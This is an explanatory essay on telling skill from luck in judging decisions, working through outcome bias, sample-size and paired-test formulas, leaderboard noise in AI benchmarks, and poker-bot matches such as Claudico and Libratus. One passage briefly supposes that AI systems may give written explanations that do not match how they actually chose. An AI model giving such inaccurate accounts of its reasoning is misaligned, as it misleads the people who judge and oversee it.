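# Luck and skill: when results can and cannot show the quality of decisions

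## How can a good decision turn out badly?

The results of most important decisions depend partly on the quality of the choice and partly on chance. A poker player can play a hand correctly and still lose, and a trader can make a fortune by buying a poor share the week before a takeover bid. Separating skill from luck is an old problem in statistics, finance and the study of games, and it has lately become a practical problem for people who test AI systems. The closest discipline is decision analysis. According to INFORMS (2026), the American society for operations research, Ronald Howard coined that name for methods of engineering good decisions.

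Decision analysts regard the difference between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards saying so. They open with a much older complaint, which they attribute to Antoine Arnauld's logic of 1662, that people blame someone who acted wisely for harm that happened by chance.

### A bet worth taking

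Suppose someone offers a bet that wins 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 with probability 0.4. Its expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by probability, is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20. Anyone who can afford to lose 100 should accept, even though they will lose four times in ten.

The people who lose this bet have made no mistake. Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the decision-maker could know at the time, and everyone who accepted the bet made the same choice on the same information. Their results differ because of outcome noise, the part of a result's variation that comes from chance and not from the decision. The bet's expected value is 20, so a win of 100 is 80 above it through good luck, and a loss of 100 is 120 below it through bad luck. Over many bets the luck averages out to zero, since 0.6 × 80 equals 0.4 × 120. In *Winning Isn't the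 Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), the statistician Mark Otto compares process to a statistical model's prediction and luck to its residual. He adds that the two are much harder to tell apart in life. They are easy to separate here only because the probabilities are given.

The usual measure of noise is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single result from the average. For this bet it is √(0.6 × 80² + 0.4 × 120²), or about 98, nearly five times the expected value that one wants to measure.

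An edge is one decision-maker's average advantage per trial over another, or over some baseline. Someone who accepts the bet has an edge of 20 over someone who declines it, and an edge of 40 over someone who misreads the odds, takes the other side, and so wins only four times in ten.

Repeating a bet makes its average result more reliable, but slowly. The standard error is the typical distance of a measured average from the true one. For independent trials, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials. After 25 bets it is 98 ÷ 5, or about 20, which is as large as the edge over declining. About 15% of people who take this good bet 25 times will be behind at the end. Quadrupling the number of bets to 100 only halves the standard error, to about 10.

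A word about what "good" means here, because a common shorthand gets it wrong. National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) describes the correct decision in poker as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. This holds when wins and losses are the same size, and otherwise it fails. A bet that wins 50 with probability 0.51 and loses 100 the rest of the time has an expected value of −23.5. A bet that wins 900 with probability 0.2 and loses 100 the rest of the time has an expected value of +100, and whoever takes it will look foolish on four days out of five. Edwards had the better formula: the evaluation of a bet depends "on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". (Money is also only a stand-in for what people care about. If the 100 is next week's rent, losing it may hurt more than winning it helps, and the calculation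 should then use how much each outcome matters to the person, which economists call expected utility.)

### Four combinations

A decision can be good or bad, and so can its result, which gives four combinations. In *Distinguishing between skill and luck in investment*, an interview with the asset manager Schroders, the investor Michael Mauboussin credits the two-by-two table of these combinations to the behavioural scientists J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker. Otto names the four cells. We can put numbers in them if we suppose that 100 people take the favourable side of the bet above and 100 take the unfavourable side.

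| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision (100 people) | Deserved win: 60 | Bad beat: 40 |
| Bad decision (100 people) | Dumb luck: 40 | Just deserts: 60 |

Eighty of the 200 people have a result that does not match the quality of their decision. Poker players call judging decisions by their results "resulting". In this table, it would mean assuming that everyone in the left column decided well and everyone in the right column decided badly. Baron and Hershey found in experiments that even people who knew all the relevant odds did this.

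Otto thinks dumb luck, in which a bad decision has a good result, is the most harmful combination, because the good result comes before anyone notices the flawed process, and people repeat what worked. That seems right, and the problem is worse when bad results are rare. The teaching site *Decision Chain* gives the example of a driver who goes a year without car insurance and has no accident. Most uninsured drivers have no accident in a given year, so their results almost never show them that the decision was bad.

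To use the table, somebody must be able to grade the decision without looking at the result. This is easy for a bet with stated odds, but it may not be for real work. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, compares each successful run with a reference built from other successful runs, and labels the runs that score badly "Lucky Passes". Some of these runs are coherent, correct work that took a different route from the reference, so an evaluator who is too ready to see luck will also misclassify good decisions.

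### What one result is worth as evidence

None of this makes results worthless. Take an observer who sees one person win and does not know which side of the bet that person took. Before the result, the observer thinks a good decision and a bad one equally likely. A good decision succeeds 60% of the time and a bad one 40%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

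P(good decision | success) = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

If the observer starts with a 50% estimate that the decision was good, one success raises it to 60% and one failure lowers it to 40%. The table also gives 60% for a success, since 60 of the 100 winners in its left column decided well. A success followed by a failure leaves the estimate at 50%. Two successes in a row raise it to about 69%, which still leaves nearly one chance in three that the decisions were bad.

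The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two success rates, 0.6 to 0.4. Each success multiplies the odds that the decision was good by 1.5, whatever those odds were to start with. If only one decision-maker in ten chooses well, a success raises the probability that the decision was good from 10% to about 14%, which leaves a chance of about 86% that the decision was bad and succeeded by luck. If good decisions succeed 51% of the time and bad ones 49%, a success raises the probability only from 50% to 51%, assuming good and bad decisions were equally likely to start with.

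Baron and Hershey hold that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. This seems to conflict with the claim that a success can raise the probability that the decision was good.

Whether a result should change an observer's judgment of a decision depends on what the observer already knows. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. The observer in the example does not know which side the bettor took or why, and the result is a clue to that missing information. An observer who already knows the side and the odds has nothing left to infer, so the result should not change that observer's judgment. Baron and Hershey use a deck of cards to make the same point about learning the odds. Someone who does not know the proportion of red cards can learn about it by drawing, but the draws teach nothing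 to someone who knows that the deck is ordinary and puts each card back.

They concede that when only the outcome is known, a bad decision is a reasonable first hypothesis for a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident. They also think outcomes deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their judges about what they knew. This could apply to fund managers, grant applicants, and AI systems whose written explanations may not match the process that produced the choice. The less a judge can see of how a decision was made, the more the judge has to rely on results, and the more the noise in those results matters.

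Poor execution, as well as bad luck, can make a good decision turn out badly. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Tasteful Agent*, a study of the choices AI agents make in long tasks. An agent may choose the right experiment and then run it with a bug. They therefore look for pairs of attempts at the same task that have equivalent histories up to some point and then take different directions, so that the choice is the main difference between them.

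### Three ways for results to fail as a grade

Sometimes the results never arrive. A scientist who drops a project will not learn what it would have found. *rTaste* (2026), which tests AI systems on research judgment, describes that judgment as deciding which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the outcomes. Most questions that nobody pursues stay unanswered. In milder cases, the results come too late to be useful. Pan and colleagues note that a wrong decision often looks reasonable when an agent makes it, and that the harm appears only after the agent has used much of its budget.

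People sometimes disagree about what a result means. A much-cited paper, for example, may be good or only fashionable. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) notes that recent efforts to measure research taste in language models mostly test how well they predict figures such as citation counts. It instead compares models' choices with the directions that human authors recommended for future work. Models repeatedly prefer other directions, and it is hard to say whether a model that does so has worse taste than the authors or better. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses records of the choices made by institutions such as journals and grant panels. These records provide plenty of data but don't establish whether the institutions chose well.

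Otto describes a disputed result from wildlife management. In a dry year with few ducks, the model that guided American hunting regulations surprisingly prescribed another liberal season, partly because a heavy harvest in a poor year would teach its users a lot. The technical team followed the model and learned afterwards that none of the regulatory teams had used their full liberal seasons. Otto leaves open whether the decision was good or other people's restraint rescued it, and further duck counts would not settle the question.

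Sometimes results arrive promptly and nobody disputes them, but they are mostly due to chance. Examples are the size of a poker pot, the balance of a trading account, and whether a forecast event happened. Such results seem like an ideal way to grade decisions, so they mislead people who would rightly be suspicious of a citation count. This is the problem of luck and skill proper. Unlike the other two problems, it has a remedy that is clear at least in principle, which is to collect more results or to measure the luck and remove its effect.

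### Why tests of AI systems depend on results

An evaluator can check a mathematics answer against a key or run tests on a piece of code, but running a business or managing a portfolio has no answer key. Human experts could grade each decision, but Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, point out that expert annotation is costly and that language models used as judges add uncontrolled variance of their own. They instead score trading simulations purely on realized performance. As they say, this eliminates judge variance entirely, but the results still depend partly on luck in the particular stretch of market.

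The same reasoning has led to several tests of AI models. Google added poker to its contests between models, saying that the models "must overcome the luck of the deal" (*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, 2026). Vals AI's *Poker Agent* has 17 models play one another over 20,000 hands. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on real prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on future events. After 57 days, all six had lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their stake on the exchange Kalshi, and Zhang and colleagues describe a clear performance hierarchy.

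Account value is an objective measure, but it can still be noisy. Each model had one account on the exchange, and the best and worst finished $1,473 apart. That gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much the same model's balance would change in a second run. *Foresight Arena* (2026) objects that trading profit mixes accuracy of prediction with market timing, position size and appetite for risk, a problem that more data would not solve. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) make the general complaint in *Instrumenting Failure* that tests that score task success "cannot distinguish a sound decision from a lucky one".

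In a simulated business, an evaluator can observe the noise directly by running the same model again. *Vending-Bench* (2025) has each model manage a simulated vending machine in five separate runs and scores it on its final net worth. Even top models sometimes fail to sell a single item. In *KiranaBench*, Churiwal, Arora and colleagues (2026) had four models each run a simulated Indian general store for 30 days, three times. Each run used a different seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a simulation, here the opening stock and cash, the customers and the suppliers. Gemma 4 made Rs 37,226 in its best month and lost Rs 40,762 in its worst. It lost Rs 3,730 on average, while the leader, Qwen3.8, made an average profit of Rs 13,683.

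Three months of results can't show whether Qwen3.8 manages a shop better than Gemma 4. Their averages are about Rs 17,400 apart, but the standard error of Gemma's average alone is roughly Rs 22,600, and three months are too few to estimate even that precisely. Churiwal and colleagues sensibly report the two models as a pair. But the same three months are enough to show that luck can't plausibly explain the gap between a simple scripted shopkeeper and the weakest model, gpt-oss. The scripted shopkeeper, which has the advantage of reading the stock directly, earned Rs 103,434, while gpt-oss lost Rs 193,411 on average, and every one of its runs was below every run of the other three models.

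## How many trials does it take to tell skill from luck?

Three months in the simulated shop were enough to tell some of the shopkeepers apart but not others, because the number of trials an evaluator needs depends on the size of the edge compared with the noise in a single result. A standard formula calculates that number from the two quantities. Most problems in practice arise because the records break the formula's assumptions.

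### The sample-size rule

Let d be the true edge per trial and s the standard deviation of a single result. The average of n independent results has a standard error of s/√n. An evaluator using that average can mistakenly credit an unskilled player with an edge or miss an edge that exists. The formula for the number of trials needed comes from limiting the chance of each mistake.

If the player has no edge, the average result follows a bell curve centered on zero and lands more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time. An evaluator who announces an edge only when the average is farther from zero than that is using a two-sided 5% test, and such a result is called "statistically significant".

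If the player does have an edge of d, the average scatters around d instead. The chance that it passes the test is the test's statistical power, and the usual target is 80%. In a bell curve, 80% of results lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. So d must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, which is itself 1.96 standard errors from zero:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n = 2.80 × s/√n

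Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × (s/d)² ≈ 7.84 × (s/d)².

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same rule for tests of language models, where each question is a trial. Because the rule divides by the square of the edge, halving the edge quadruples the number of trials needed.

A player who stakes 1 on each even-money bet and has a 55% chance of winning it has an edge of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 per bet. The standard deviation is very nearly 1, so the rule gives 7.84 × 100 = 784 bets. Over 784 bets the player expects a profit of about 78, and a profit of 55 or more passes the test. After only 100 bets, the player has about an 18% chance of having won 50 or fewer, and so of having made no profit despite the edge.

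| True share of even bets won | Edge per unit staked | Bets needed | Chance of 50 wins or fewer in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 196 | 3% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 784 | 18% |
| 52% | 0.04 | 4,900 | 38% |
| 51% | 0.02 | 19,600 | 46% |

A short record can mislead even when it passes the test. With 100 bets, the threshold is about 60 wins. The 55% player reaches it less than one time in five, and when they do, their record shows an edge at least twice its true size.

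The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the evaluator fixed n in advance, and that nobody picked the player for having a good record. It also requires enough results for their average to follow a bell curve, so it doesn't work for records where the event that matters has never happened.

### Comparing two agents

The calculation so far compares a player with a fixed baseline, the zero profit of someone who doesn't bet. A rival's average is also a noisy measurement, so comparing two agents takes more trials. If each has n separate trials, the variance of the difference between their averages is s²/n + s²/n, twice what it was before, and the rule becomes n ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)² for each agent. Each agent therefore needs twice as many trials as before, which makes four times as many in total. Telling a 55% player from a 50% one would take about 1,570 bets from each if they bet separately.

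The same arithmetic suggests that an evaluator would need about 80 simulated months from each model, rather than the study's three, to distinguish Qwen3.8 from Gemma 4 in the shop simulation. This rough estimate assumes that both models' profits vary as much as Gemma 4's did and that the true gap is the one observed.

Evaluators can often do better by giving both agents the same trials, such as the same exam questions or the same deals of cards. They then analyse the difference between the two results on each trial, and anything that affects both agents equally, such as an easy question, cancels out. If r is the correlation between the agents' results on the same trial, then

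n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − r) × (s/d)² shared trials.

Pairing does not reduce the number of trials when the correlation between the two agents' results, r, is 0. It halves the number when r = 0.5 and cuts it to a tenth when r = 0.9. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between small open language models and found that a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired one. The paper also warns that it is easy to apply the factor 1 − r to the formula for a single agent by mistake. For models with 65% and 60% accuracy and r = 0.3, this gives 515 shared questions instead of the correct 1,028.

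In Miller's example, two models' scores on each question are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator wants to detect a gap of 3 percentage points. Miller uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference between the scores and calculates that the test needs 969 questions. But the stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727. If each model had its own set of questions, the number would be about 1,450.

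Those figures also assume that the evaluator can directly observe each model's probability of answering correctly. If each model instead answers each question once and is marked right or wrong, the randomness of the answers raises the requirement to about 3,600 questions. Pairing can't remove this randomness because the two models don't share it, but averaging ten answers to each question brings the requirement back down to about 1,000.

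In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both kinds of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the noise from a model's own answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the observed gap between two models that each solve about half the problems must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

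These are the smallest observed gaps that count as significant, and a true gap of that size would pass the test only half the time. For an unpaired test to detect a true gap 80% of the time (80% power), the gap must be about 15 points rather than 11. People who plan a test from its margin of error alone often miss this.

### Trials that share their luck

Many records contain far fewer independent trials than they appear to. One surprise in an election can make a forecaster wrong on a dozen related questions, and one good year for technology shares can lift every position in a portfolio. If every pair of results in a record has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The record then carries as much information as a smaller number of independent trials, its effective sample size:

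effective n = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Even a correlation of 0.05 between trials makes 100 trials only as informative as about 17 independent ones, and 1,000 trials as informative as 19.6. If ρ is the correlation, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ, or 20 here, however many trials there are. This is because part of the luck is common to all the trials, and adding more trials of the same kind doesn't average it out. With 20 independent even bets, an evaluator could reliably detect only a player who wins roughly 80% of the time. If ρ is 0.05, the same limit applies to a record of a million bets.

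The limit is less severe when trials fall into groups with separate luck, because the evaluator can add more groups. With m trials in each group, the divisor becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error was about three times the naive estimate, so the test provides roughly as much information as 1,000 independent questions.

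Correlation between questions can make even a gap that looks huge hard to tell from luck. Kotawala examined the ten leading open models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap. But much of the gap came from particular subjects. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, it multiplied the number of questions needed by 31.5, to 13,621, more than the test contains.

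What counts as one trial depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on the older test MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. All 15 models had clearly separate ranks when they treated each answer as a trial, but the ranks overlapped when they treated each subject as one, and three models could plausibly be fourth.

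Both analyses use the same answers and average scores, but counting each answer as a trial supports claims only about these particular questions. Someone choosing a model for new work usually wants to know about subjects the test left out. For that purpose, each subject counts as one trial, so the record contains 57 trials, not 570,000.

### The best of many

Suppose that 20 agents with no skill each produce an independent record. The best record will be, on average, about 1.9 standard errors above the true mean. If each agent makes 100 even bets, the luckiest will win about 59 on average, more than the 55 wins expected from a skilled player with a 55% chance of winning each bet. The best record's expected lead over the true mean grows slowly with the number of agents, to 2.5 standard errors for 100 agents and 3.2 for 1,000.

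The chance that at least one of the 20 passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A two-sided test can also flag an agent as worse than average, so the chance that at least one looks significantly better is about 40%. In either case, the test gives little protection to someone who sees only the winner, which is why backtested trading strategies have a bad reputation.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of agents tested. With 20 agents, each must pass at the 0.25% level, so the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 3.02 standard errors, and the 55% player needs about 1,500 bets instead of 784. That increase is smaller than most people expect, but the evaluator has to know how many agents there were, and often there is no visible trace of the unsuccessful ones.

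Selecting the highest scorer also inflates the winning score, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on public leaderboards of AI models. In February 2026, the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, had 173 entries, with two systems tied for first at 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller random sets of these tasks, ranked the systems on each set, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling to the full number of tasks, they estimated the inflation at 0.9 percentage points.

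The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. Across 14 leaderboards, the estimate ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest came from a test with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, for the same reason that halving any standard error does.

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking systems on half of each test's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

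Shrinkage is an older remedy that works for everyone in the group, winner or not. It pulls each observed score toward the group average, and it pulls harder when the score is noisier:

estimate = group average + B × (observed score − group average),

where B is the variance of true skill in the group divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error.

Suppose players' true win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and one player has won 60 of 100 bets. The standard error is 5 points, so B = 4 ÷ (4 + 25), or about 0.14, and the best estimate of the player's true win rate is 51.4%. If the player had won 600 of 1,000 bets, B would be about 0.62 and the estimate would be 56.2%.

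If the assumed spread of skill is right, a shrunken estimate needs no further correction when the player was ranked first, because the shrinkage already accounts for extreme scores being mostly luck. But an evaluator would need records from many players to measure that spread. In this example, luck alone would give the players' observed win rates a standard deviation of 5 points, and differences in skill raise it only to about 5.4.

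### Checking a running record

People usually check a record while it is still growing. A fund manager looks at the account every month, and the developers of an AI system can rerun a test until they get a score they like. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance that luck alone will produce one.

An unskilled player has a 5% chance of passing a single test at the 5% level. If the evaluator tests the record at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to about 19%. This is lower than it would be for ten separate records, because each check includes all the earlier results. The chance keeps growing with the number of checks, and an unskilled player will eventually pass if the evaluator keeps checking indefinitely.

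Fixing the number of trials beforehand solves the problem. When that is impractical, an evaluator can use an "anytime-valid" test, whose threshold is high enough that the chance of ever crossing it by luck stays below 5%. Kotawala argues that public leaderboards need such tests because new models arrive continually, and calculates that on MMLU-Pro these tests require about 2.15 times as many questions as a conventional test. The models in fifth and sixth place were 1.88 points apart, and a single conventional test gave a p-value of about 0.00006, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap that large about six times in 100,000. Even this gap falls just short of the anytime-valid requirement.

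Neither remedy helps someone who receives a finished record from an interested party. A manager can choose when to start publishing results, and a developer can choose which run to submit, without the reader seeing what was left out. The reader therefore can't work out the true false-positive rate from the record, however long it is.

### What leaderboards can resolve

Public rankings of language models use tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, far more trials than most human track records contain. Yet several 2026 studies found that many models ranked next to each other scored too closely to tell which was better.

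Kotawala calls a gap resolved if it is at least 2.80 standard errors, the same distance as in the sample-size rule. Among the 40 comparisons between small models, none of the seven gaps of 2 points or less was resolved, while all 23 gaps above 5 points were. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were unresolved, rising to six after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject. The six is a rough figure, because there are only 14 subjects and other ways of grouping the questions gave five to nine.

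Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models from 2024 and found that three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. The smallest significant gap was 1.5 points, on a test of 14,042 questions. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so could not compare the models question by question. An analysis that did so would probably find more of the gaps significant.

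Some tests of language models have no answer key, so another language model judges the answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four such judges evaluate ten models ten times. For the main judge, four to six of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were indistinguishable from noise, depending on the test. The judge reversed about 5% of its individual verdicts between runs, but it put the same models at the top every time. The uncertainty in the ranking came mostly from the limited sample of prompts, so a new set of prompts might change the ranking even if rerunning the judge gives the same leaders.

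*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, has the most pessimistic figures. Only two of its 38 pairs of neighbouring scores in question answering had confidence intervals that did not overlap, and only seven of 38 in summarization. But this criterion is too strict, because for two equally noisy scores it requires a gap about 40% larger than an ordinary unpaired test does. A paired test would usually require an even smaller gap.

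| Study | Ranking | Criterion | Neighbours not separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotawala | Top ten open models on MMLU-Pro | Paired, 80% power | 4 of 9; 6 of 9 with questions grouped by subject |
| Chandrahas | Nine models from 2024 on MMLU | Unpaired, corrected for 36 comparisons | 3 of 8 |
| Ayyagari | Ten models, main judge | Resampling of prompts and runs | 4 to 6 of 9 |
| *MÖVE* | Question answering | Overlapping confidence intervals | 36 of 38 |
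| *MÖVE* | Summarization | Overlapping confidence intervals | 31 of 38 |

The criteria in these rows differ too much to average. Most of the models are well behind the current best, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on their age. Wang found that on many tests the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. For scores near 79% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points, so a true gap must be about 5 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a gap of 0.8 points, the median improvement on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, with the same probability would take about 20,000 tasks.

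The rankings still have some value, since a model in first place is very probably better than one in fiftieth. Xu and colleagues sort systems into tiers to express the uncertainty, and put 13 of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified in the top tier. When they redrew the sample of tasks, the two leading systems each came first about 30% of the time, and the third-place system came first 26% of the time.

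Readers most need a range of plausible ranks to be right when models are close, but ranges from ordinary resampling can be unreliable when models tie. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini found that these ranges contained the true rank 98% of the time when models differed, but only 66% of the time when some were exactly tied. Xu and colleagues draw smaller sets of tasks for this reason.

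### When less certainty is enough

A manager who must choose between two agents today may not need the 5% standard. It exists to keep false claims out of the scientific record, but the manager has to pick an agent whether or not the evidence meets it. If both agents cost the same and the manager had no earlier reason to prefer either, the sensible choice is whichever is ahead, however small the lead.

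This objection is largely right. Someone who backs the 55% player whenever the record shows a profit will choose correctly about 90% of the time after 164 bets, about a fifth of the 784 that the standard rule requires. Choosing the worse of two close rivals also tends to do little harm, because the loss on each future trial is only the small difference between them.

A weaker standard causes more errors when there are many candidates and few are good. Suppose one player in ten wins 55% of even bets, the rest win 50%, and the power is still 80%.

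| Chance that an unskilled player passes | Bets needed per player | Share of those who pass who are skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (the usual two-sided 5% test) | 784 | 78% |
| 5% | 618 | 64% |
| 10% | 451 | 47% |
| 20% | 283 | 31% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom reduces the number of bets by almost two-thirds, but most of the players who pass are then lucky rather than skilled. That tradeoff may be excellent if passing leads to a second trial, but it is terrible if passing gives a player control of a pension fund.

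Out of 100 players, about 26 pass the weakest standard, of whom 8 are skilled. If those 26 each make 283 new bets, about 10 pass the same standard again, of whom 6 or 7 are skilled. The two rounds take about 36,000 bets in total. A single round at the 5% standard takes about 62,000, and the proportion of skilled players among those who pass is the same, but 8 skilled players pass instead of 6 or 7. The second round must use only new results, because selection inflates the survivors' first-round scores.

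Leaderboard users face a similar trade-off. Xu and colleagues identified their leading tier of 13 systems using ranges that cover 80% of each system's redrawn ranks. With 95% ranges, the tier grows to 24 systems, and with 99% ranges, to 29. A buyer who uses the 80% ranges has fewer systems to try but is more likely to leave out the best one.

A gap can meet any standard of significance and still be too small to matter. With enough questions, even a trivial gap becomes significant, as happened among the middle-ranked models when Neuhof and Benjamini counted every answer on MMLU as a trial. They suggest testing whether the gap exceeds a margin chosen in advance, such as 2 percentage points. This takes more data, because d in the formula becomes the distance between the true gap and the margin. Showing that a 3-point gap exceeds 2 points takes nine times as many questions as showing that it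 exceeds zero.

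## How many hands of poker show who plays better, and can luck be subtracted?

Poker is a good place to try out the sample-size rule because researchers have measured both good players' edges and the noise in their results. Most of this research uses heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards then appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. "No-limit" means that a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. Before seeing any cards, one player puts in a small blind and the other a big blind, which is twice as large. A player who doesn't want to match a bet can fold, giving up the hand and the chips already in the middle.

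Poker players measure win rates in big blinds per 100 hands, or bb/100. If the big blind is 100 chips, someone who wins 50,000 chips in 10,000 hands has won 500 big blinds, which is 5 bb/100. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's win rate at about 5 bb/100.

### The cost of detecting a professional's edge

Suppose the result of 100 hands has a standard deviation of 100 big blinds, twenty times the professional's edge. The rule from the previous section then gives 7.84 × (100/5)² = 3,136 blocks of 100 hands, or about 314,000 hands.

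The true standard deviation is often higher. In *AIVAT* (2017), Burch, Schmid and colleagues had a poker program play a million heads-up hands against itself, with a big blind of 2 chips. The standard deviation of a single hand was 25.96 chips, or about 13 big blinds. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of hands, so over 100 hands it is ten times as large, about 130 big blinds. With that much variation, the professional needs about 530,000 hands.

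| True edge (bb/100) | Hands needed, standard deviation 100 | Hands needed, standard deviation 130 | Chance of being behind after 10,000 hands, standard deviation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,960,000 | 3,300,000 | 42% |
| 5 | 314,000 | 530,000 | 31% |
| 10 | 78,000 | 130,000 | 16% |
| 20 | 20,000 | 33,000 | 2% |

A win rate also depends on the opponents. Over half a million hands, both the opponents and the player will change, so it is unclear whose edge the final average measures.

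### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

In April and May 2015, four leading heads-up specialists each played 20,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Together they won 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, the university's announcement (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a "statistical tie" because the lead fell just short of statistical significance. In it, Tuomas Sandholm, the professor who directed Claudico's development, called even a tie "a tremendous achievement". Card Player headlined its report *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot* and put the university's phrase in quotation marks.

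Ganzfried, one of Claudico's creators, agreed with the poker press. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (2015), he called the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans", significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level.

Ganzfried's description is better. If those levels come from a two-sided test, the standard error was between 4.7 and 5.6 bb/100. With a standard error of 5, the 95% range for the humans' true edge runs from about −0.6 to 19 bb/100. A true tie is near the bottom of that range, and an edge of 18 fits the data about as well as an edge of zero. The match was also too short for a non-significant result to mean much. With the same standard error, it had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a true edge of 5 bb/100, and the edge had to be about 14 bb/100 for that chance to reach 80%. Burch and colleagues note that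 professionals consider a margin above 9 bb/100 huge.

The humans' lead had looked stronger at halfway. Crowe (2015) reported in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* that they were 626,892 chips ahead after 42,100 hands, a rate of 14.9 bb/100. That is roughly two standard errors above zero, so their win might have been statistically significant if the match had ended there. Over the remaining 37,900 hands, they won at only 2.8 bb/100.

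Part of that change may have been real, because Claudico's developers removed its largest bets partway through the match. They believed it chose its bluffing hands badly. The 80,000 hands were therefore played by two slightly different versions of the program. Dong Kim, one of the four professionals, later told Ganzfried that the players' own analysis showed Claudico profiting from those bets. Whether that profit came from skill can't be determined from a few days of results.

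### Libratus

Carnegie Mellon's next challenger, Libratus, played four specialists for 20 days in January 2017. After 120,000 hands it led by 1,766,250 chips, as the university reported in *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That lead equals 14.7 bb/100. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* gives a p-value of 0.0002, assuming the hands are independent.

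The hands were not quite independent, because both sides were learning. Each night Libratus computed better responses to some of the bet sizes the humans had used most. But the margin was about 3.7 standard errors, so the result would stay significant unless dependence between hands nearly doubled the standard error.

The p-value implies a standard deviation of about 140 big blinds per 100 hands. This is slightly higher than Burch and colleagues measured, which makes sense because their players had 100 big blinds each, while Libratus and its opponents had 200. Libratus's match was 1.5 times as long as Claudico's, which makes the same margin about 1.2 times as large in standard errors. The rest of the difference came from Libratus's margin, which was 1.6 times as large as the margin in Claudico's match.

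The four professionals and Libratus played 6,000 hands a day. At that pace, the 314,000 hands in the first calculation would take more than seven weeks. Few research groups can pay for that, so researchers have looked for ways to remove luck from the results they already have.

### Subtracting luck when its average is known

In a toy game, the dealer gives the player a red or a black card with equal probability. With a red card, the player wins either 16 or 6, and with a black card, the player loses either 4 or 14, with equal chances in each case. The player's edge is the average of the four results, +1. The standard deviation is 11.2, so the sample-size rule requires 980 rounds.

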